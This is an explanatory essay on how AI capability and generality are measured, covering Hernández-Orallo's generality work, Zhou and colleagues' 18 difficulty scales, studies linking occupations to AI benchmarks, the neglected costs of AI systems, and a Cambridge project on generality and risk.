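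Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, nevertheless used the population approach to ask whether better AI systems are also more general. Spearman had split his subjects by ability and found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in the low-ability group but only 0.47 in the normal group. This result led to the "law" that general intelligence matters less as ability rises, which psychologists still dispute. One objection is that able groups vary less among themselves, which leaves less for a general factor to explain. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when able people received harder problems.

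Hernández-Orallo tested the law on the 23 programs from the video game competition, treating each level of each game as a separate task. The average correlation across the 245 tasks was 0.106, so success at one game was a weak predictor of success at another. He concluded that the best programs were not really general-purpose game players. He then compared groups of weaker and stronger programs and found no sign of diminishing returns. A second study, with very simple programs acting in small artificial worlds, found no sign of them either.

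The 2021 results suggest the same, with a clear decline in generality in only one of the two iris analyses. But Spearman's law concerns correlations between tests, so applying it to the correlation between individual generality and capability is a reinterpretation. The competition data are also limited, because 23 programs are few to split into groups. Hernández-Orallo did not claim to have established the opposite law.

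### Does everything depend on the choice of difficulty?

Before calculating anything, an evaluator has to choose the tasks and decide how difficult each one is, and these choices can change the result. In the iris data, when difficulty depended on how many similar flowers belonged to another species, the most capable classifier was a neural network, and more capable classifiers tended to be less general. When difficulty depended on how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a linear discriminant was the most capable, and the correlation between capability and generality became positive.

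Even changing the scale of difficulty can alter the results, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledged in his 2018 notes. Agents A and B both have a capability of 5. If an evaluator squares every difficulty, the order of the tasks stays the same, but A's capability becomes 25 and B's becomes 50. If the evaluator takes square roots instead, A's capability is higher, at about 2.2 against 1.6 for B. Only A's perfect generality stays the same under every such change, because A's curve is still a step.

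The choice of tasks limits what "general" can mean. A person with high generality on the maze test is consistent at mazes, but this doesn't show that the person is good at anything else.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accepted that difficulty is central to their approach. They recommended deriving it from the task, for instance from the number of elements in a problem, the distortion in an image or the resources needed for a solution. They also wanted tests to range from tasks that every agent solves to tasks that none can solve. They thought that evaluators can learn something even from imperfect measures of difficulty, and that researchers may eventually find one that applies to all tasks.

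This reply leaves low generality hard to interpret, because it can mean either that an agent is specialised or that the evaluator has misjudged which tasks are hard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves treated the average generality of a group as a sign of how well the difficulty measure explained the group's behaviour. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs an independent check on the difficulty scale. The obvious check is whether the scale predicts how a system will do on tasks it has not yet attempted.

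### Eighteen scales for language models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, replaced the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. Each scale has a written guide to levels from 0 to "5+". They made prediction a central test of the method.

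Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual a task is and how long it takes, since these can make a task harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they need no better grasp of arithmetic. A separate figure measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

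GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale. To measure each scale separately, they counted a question only if none of its other demands was higher than the one they were measuring. They defined a model's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

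Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone filled the test with copies of the hardest questions, its score would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

A profile of 18 abilities also shows where a model is specialised, which a single generality figure does not. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at social understanding, though only about 300 questions tested that. The ratings also showed weaknesses in the benchmarks. For example, a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning made substantial demands on many other abilities.

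The team trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings whether a given language model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a version of Llama they had trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions, and with a method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The scores below are averages that give more weight to more accurate language models. A score of 0.5 means a method distinguishes successes from failures no better than chance, and 1 means it does so perfectly.

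| New to the predictor | Ratings on the scales | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the scales grows as the questions become less familiar, which is good evidence that they capture difficulty. The method also takes little compute once the ratings exist. Training a predictor for one language model took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version. But predictions for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

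*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. The preprint's scores are not directly comparable with this figure because they measure how well a predictor ranks successes above failures, not the percentage of correct predictions.

Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) applies 16 of them to select small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark, which makes testing cheaper.

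The scales cover only text, and few of the questions require a system to act and adapt over time, so they provide little evidence about autonomy. The scales also have too few questions at the highest levels. The best models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, and developers have released much stronger models since. Zhou and colleagues proposed a second guide for levels 5 to 10, which raters would apply only to questions already marked "5+". Ratings below that level would stay the same, so evaluators could still compare new models with old ones.

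## What did this group say about AI progress, work and risk?

Some of AEGAP's organisers also studied AI's effect on jobs, what systems cost to build and whether they are dangerous, none of which a score for capability or generality measures. The workshop paper on work was *A multidisciplinary task-based perspective for evaluating the impact of AI autonomy* (Fernández-Macías, Gómez and colleagues, 2018), a position paper with no experiment. Four of its seven authors worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and two others, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, were AEGAP organisers.

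### Two meanings of "task"

Economists define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and an occupation as a bundle of tasks. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Two people who call themselves lawyers may share a field of knowledge but do quite different tasks.

Fernández-Macías and colleagues used a scheme that classifies tasks by their content and by the methods and tools involved. Physical tasks act on things, intellectual tasks on information and social tasks on people. Methods and tools cover how much autonomy, teamwork and routine the work involves and what technology the worker uses.

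Many economists think routine is the main thing that makes a task easy to automate. This scheme treats routine as part of a task's methods, so an employer can change how routine a task is without changing its content. In the 20th century, factory owners followed Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" and divided jobs into small standard steps, which machines later took over. A task that looks hard to automate may therefore become easier once someone reorganises it.

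Computer scientists originally thought of a task as turning an input into an output. Benchmarks still mostly work this way, with a data set, a specified format, correct answers and a score. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, packages human work similarly, for instance as a request to name the colour of a car in a photo. Fernández-Macías and colleagues called this packaging "encapsulation". They considered it "a major criterion" for automation, though not a strict precondition, and complained that it had narrowed AI research. Newer systems could already handle tasks defined by a starting state and a goal, such as "clean a room".

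### What a lawyer's job requires

They proposed a three-step plan for assessing AI's effect on work. Researchers would first describe the labour market in terms of occupations, tasks, skills and abilities. They would then map human tasks and AI tasks onto a common framework, and finally study how progress in AI affects that map.

A lawyer's job illustrates the third step. AI might take over one task, such as searching legal databases. It might acquire a skill, such as arguing from evidence that could include false testimony, or an ability, such as learning a new legal procedure. Or it might imitate the whole occupation.

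The database search is easy to encapsulate, because a query goes in and documents come out. But deciding what to search for and when to stop takes autonomy, and handling a case unlike any earlier one takes generality. If the machine lacks both, the law firm has to pay a person to do that work. Fernández-Macías and colleagues expected more autonomous systems to need less supervision and more general ones to need less retraining for each new task. They also warned that systems usually become less reliable as they gain either quality.

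Fernández-Macías and colleagues saw a historical paradox. Autonomy and generality distinguish human labour from every machine so far, yet economic growth has depended on dividing work into narrow, closely managed jobs that use less of both. Machines take over the routine jobs, people move to work that needs more flexibility, and employers then start to divide up that work as well. Human labour has survived many rounds of this process. They thought AI with human-like autonomy and generality could abruptly change this pattern, because displaced workers would no longer have an advantage over machines.

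### From occupations to benchmarks

Most of the same researchers soon carried out the plan. Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues introduced a map from work to AI benchmarks in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (2020). Tolan, Pesole and colleagues used it to rank 119 occupations in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021). They described each occupation by 59 tasks, taken from surveys of workers and from O\*NET, an American database of occupations. They linked the tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, such as planning and communication, and the abilities to 328 benchmarks.

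Using abilities as a middle step makes it possible to connect work with benchmarks that were not designed for it. For example, a program needs memory and planning to play Go well, and these abilities are useful in many jobs, even though hardly any job requires playing Go.

Scores on different benchmarks are not comparable, so Tolan and colleagues measured the attention each benchmark received by its share of the documents in an archive of AI news and research. An occupation has a high "exposure" score if it depends on abilities that AI researchers are working on intensively. Office clerks, doctors and teachers were more exposed than cleaners, waiters and shop salespeople, and exposure tended to rise with wages. The score ranks occupations but does not give the probability that AI will replace anyone. Tolan and colleagues thought AI was more likely to assist people in the exposed occupations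 than to replace them.

They acknowledged that research attention is not the same as progress, and the difference may be large. For example, they found almost no research activity on social interaction, but in a study that Hernández-Orallo co-wrote five years later, social understanding was among the language models' best abilities.

### Asking employees what their work requires

The 2018 position paper asked how to tell whether a worker, human or machine, is suitable for a set of tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for answering this in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*.

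They inferred the abilities of six AI systems from 19,535 benchmark questions, using the rating method of Zhou and colleagues. They began with 18 abilities, dropped two on which their AI raters disagreed, and merged the rest into eight groups. Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of work each chose their five most important activities and designed a "robot helper" for each one by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.

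The suitability score, S, combines the two sets of results. If c is a system's level on an ability, measured on a logarithmic scale, and w is the share of points that employees gave that ability, then:

log S = Σ w · c

Suppose employees give language 60% of the points and planning 40%, and a system has a level of 4 in language and 2 in planning. Its score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. A system with better language and worse planning could get the same score, which would be misleading for work that a single bad plan can ruin. The points also measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the work requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommended using the scores to choose which uses of AI to pilot, not as a substitute for pilots.

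| Ability | Average level of the six systems |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 |
| Social understanding | 4.08 |
| Language | 4.02 |
| Integrating information and control | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 |
| Keeping track of unseen objects | 0.29 |

Employees gave planning a high weight in nearly every activity, so the systems were weak at something that most work needs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 in planning, against 2.37 for the next best system. Several of the others were small or old models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The high result for social understanding also calls for caution because it comes from written questions, and Prunty and colleagues themselves warned that a model can answer questions about other people's minds by matching patterns in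 its training data.

### Comparing the maps with actual use

Other researchers start from what people do with AI. *Working with AI* (2025) separates the user's goal in a conversation from what the AI does. If a lawyer asks how to structure a contract, the lawyer's goal is drafting and the AI is giving advice. This helps distinguish assisting with a task from performing it, which an exposure score cannot do. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues, who argue that benchmarks of occupational tasks lean towards software development. A map built on such benchmarks could have the same bias.

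*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET by whether they mainly involve doing something or checking it. Complex surgery counts as doing, and comparing a document with a fixed standard counts as checking. The distinction bears on a question Fernández-Macías and colleagues asked in 2018 about what new work people would get supervising AI, and how much of that work AI would later take over.

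The same study compares the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do with a measure of observed use from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The correlation is 0.60 across all matched occupations and 0.48 among cognitive ones. A correlation of 0.48 leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained, so estimates of capability are a poor guide to where people use AI. Observed use also has limits, since it reflects how people use today's systems and, as Prunty and colleagues pointed out, goes out of date with them.

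Researchers still use abilities to link jobs to AI. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) combines O\*NET's ratings of 52 abilities with estimates of AI capability. Those estimates draw on both benchmarks and reports from companies such as McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, so it is hard to separate what AI systems have demonstrated from what businesses report about them.

### The costs behind a score

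Whether an employer automates a task also depends on the price. A month before the workshop, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* that researchers focus on performance and neglect its costs. Four of the six authors were AEGAP organisers, but the paper does not mention the workshop. The Valencia group's publication list includes the paper only as a preprint, but it lists the future-of-work paper the same way, so the list doesn't show whether anyone presented the costs paper in Stockholm.

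Martínez-Plumed and colleagues listed eight kinds of cost. A 2022 revision, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, added the last two kinds in this table and supplied the examples the table is based on.

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Live traffic information for a self-driving car |
| Expert knowledge | A user's view of which spam-filter errors matter most |
| Software | The libraries that a planning program depends on |
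| Hardware | A drone's 3D radar |
| Human oversight | Recalibrating a robot by hand |
| Computation | Processor time for comparing a new case with all stored ones |
| Network | Keeping delivery drones connected |
| Calendar time | The weeks an assistant needs to find patterns in someone's habits |
| Size | The 40 MB of storage that one image network needs |
| Energy | The 0.4 watts that an idle voice assistant draws |

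Some of these costs arise once, and others arise for every new user or application. If C is the initial cost and Cⱼ the cost of application j, the total is C + ΣCⱼ. Suppose one speech recogniser costs $100,000 to develop and $100 to adapt to each user, while a more general one costs $1 million to develop and $10 per user. The general system becomes cheaper after 10,000 users. Many AI methods have many potential users, so this is an economic argument for generality.

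Companies saved money on staff when they introduced automated phone menus, but their customers lost time and got frustrated. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wanted assessments of progress to include such effects on other people, which benchmarks don't measure.

Combining the dimensions into a single figure would require everyone to agree on how much each one matters. They suggested looking instead at the Pareto surface, the set of systems that cannot be improved on one dimension without getting worse on another. A new system that matches the best accuracy with half the computation expands this surface, even though it sets no accuracy record. They also saw value in systems slightly behind the surface if these offered more flexible trade-offs or took a radically different approach, because the dominant approach might stall.

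### Go and Atari

Their first case study was DeepMind's series of Go programs. They compared the programs' playing strength, computation and human input, and measured human input by the rating of the players a program had learned from. To put different processors on one scale, they counted one second-generation TPU, Google's AI chip, as 36 graphics processors or 180 ordinary ones.

In the 2018 version, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the Pareto surface. AlphaGo Zero played better than the earlier AlphaGo Fan, used less computation by the researchers' count and learned from no human games. AlphaZero was not on the surface, and they attributed its importance to its generality, since it also played chess and shogi. In the revision, AlphaGo Master replaced AlphaGo Lee.

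The computation figures omit the games that AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero played against themselves to produce training data. According to the revision, these games took most of the programs' computing, but the researchers left them out because only the AlphaZero paper gave the amount. The finding that AlphaGo Zero needed less computation than its predecessors therefore rests on figures that exclude most of what it used.

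The second case study covered programs that learn to play Atari games. These are some of the figures from the revision, where a score of 100 corresponds to a human reference player:

| System | Training | Workers listed | Processor-days counted | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Linear (2012) | 17 days | 1 | 17 | 14 |
| DQN (2015) | 8 days, graphics processor | 1 | 40 | 93 |
| Evolution strategies (2017) | 1 hour | 1 | 0.04 | 40 |
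| Reactor, longer run (2017) | 4 days | 11 | 4 | 292 |
| Rainbow (2017) | 10 days, graphics processor | 1 | 40 | 232 |

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues placed versions of Reactor, evolution strategies and Best Linear on the Pareto surface. They concluded that researchers had at first ignored computation and later paid more attention to efficiency.

These figures do not fully support the result. Evolution strategies beat Best Linear on both score and computation, so Best Linear should not be on the surface. The count also leaves out machines working in parallel. Reactor's 11 workers ran for four days, or 44 processor-days. That is slightly more than the 40 counted for Rainbow, so Reactor did not use less computation. The entry for evolution strategies implies that one processor handled a billion frames in an hour, or nearly 280,000 per second, which is implausible.

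The errors partly support the paper's complaint, because its authors had to estimate many costs that the original papers left out. They found no account of hardware for any of the 20 Atari entries or the five Go programs. For the revision, they also looked at Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant, and found that the companies' documentation did not directly provide any of the costs on their list.

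Some evaluations in 2026 still leave out cost, including one by a member of the group. The suitability score of Prunty and colleagues has no term for cost, so an expensive system and a cheap one with the same abilities get the same score. An employer using the score to choose between them would have to compare their prices separately.

### Generality and risk

The documented AEGAP material covers risk far less than work. AEGAP's call mentions risk in half an entry, and Bieger and Thórisson discussed trustworthiness in air traffic control. Fernández-Macías and colleagues briefly asked for thorough evaluation and accountability where AI affects court cases, medical treatment, college admissions or hiring. Outside the documented AEGAP papers, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues remarked that a Pareto surface could serve as a warning when it shows that a powerful capability needs few resources, since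 malicious actors may then be able to obtain it.

Two of the organisers, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, led a project on risk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, funded it. CSER's project page, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, sets out questions rather than findings and does not connect the project to AEGAP.

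The central idea is that a system can become more powerful by handling harder tasks or a wider range of them, and that these raise different safety questions. The page contrasts a machine translator with a household assistant that keeps taking on new daily tasks. The translator's errors are confined to translation, whereas each new task gives the assistant another way to go wrong. The researchers asked whether a general system with limited capability might be safer than a specialised one with high capability. They also asked whether "breadth growth" could replace the usual picture of a sudden explosion in performance, and whether that would suggest safer ways to develop AGI. They planned to examine these questions for many designs, from reinforcement learning to cognitive architectures and "oracles", which only answer questions.

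One serious doubt is that the harm a task can do doesn't depend on how difficult it is. Deleting a company's records is easy, so an assistant restricted to easy tasks could still do it if it had access, while a Go program far better than any human player could not. Risk may depend more on what a system has access to and which abilities it combines than on its overall capability or generality.

The word "generality" is also a problem because it has two meanings here. In the formula of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, a system is highly general if it succeeds consistently up to some level of difficulty, which makes its failures easier to predict. More generality in this sense could make a system safer, whereas the project's concern is the range of things a system can do.

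The project could have addressed both points, because its researchers had not settled whether to define generality by tasks, goals or "dominance", and they asked how generality relates to risk instead of assuming that it increases risk. A definition based on dominance would at least cover what a system can do to others. Prunty and colleagues give a separate reason to measure consistency. They argue that a weaker system with systematic failures is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can put safeguards where they expect the failures. Those safeguards would not stop someone from using a reliable system to cause harm.
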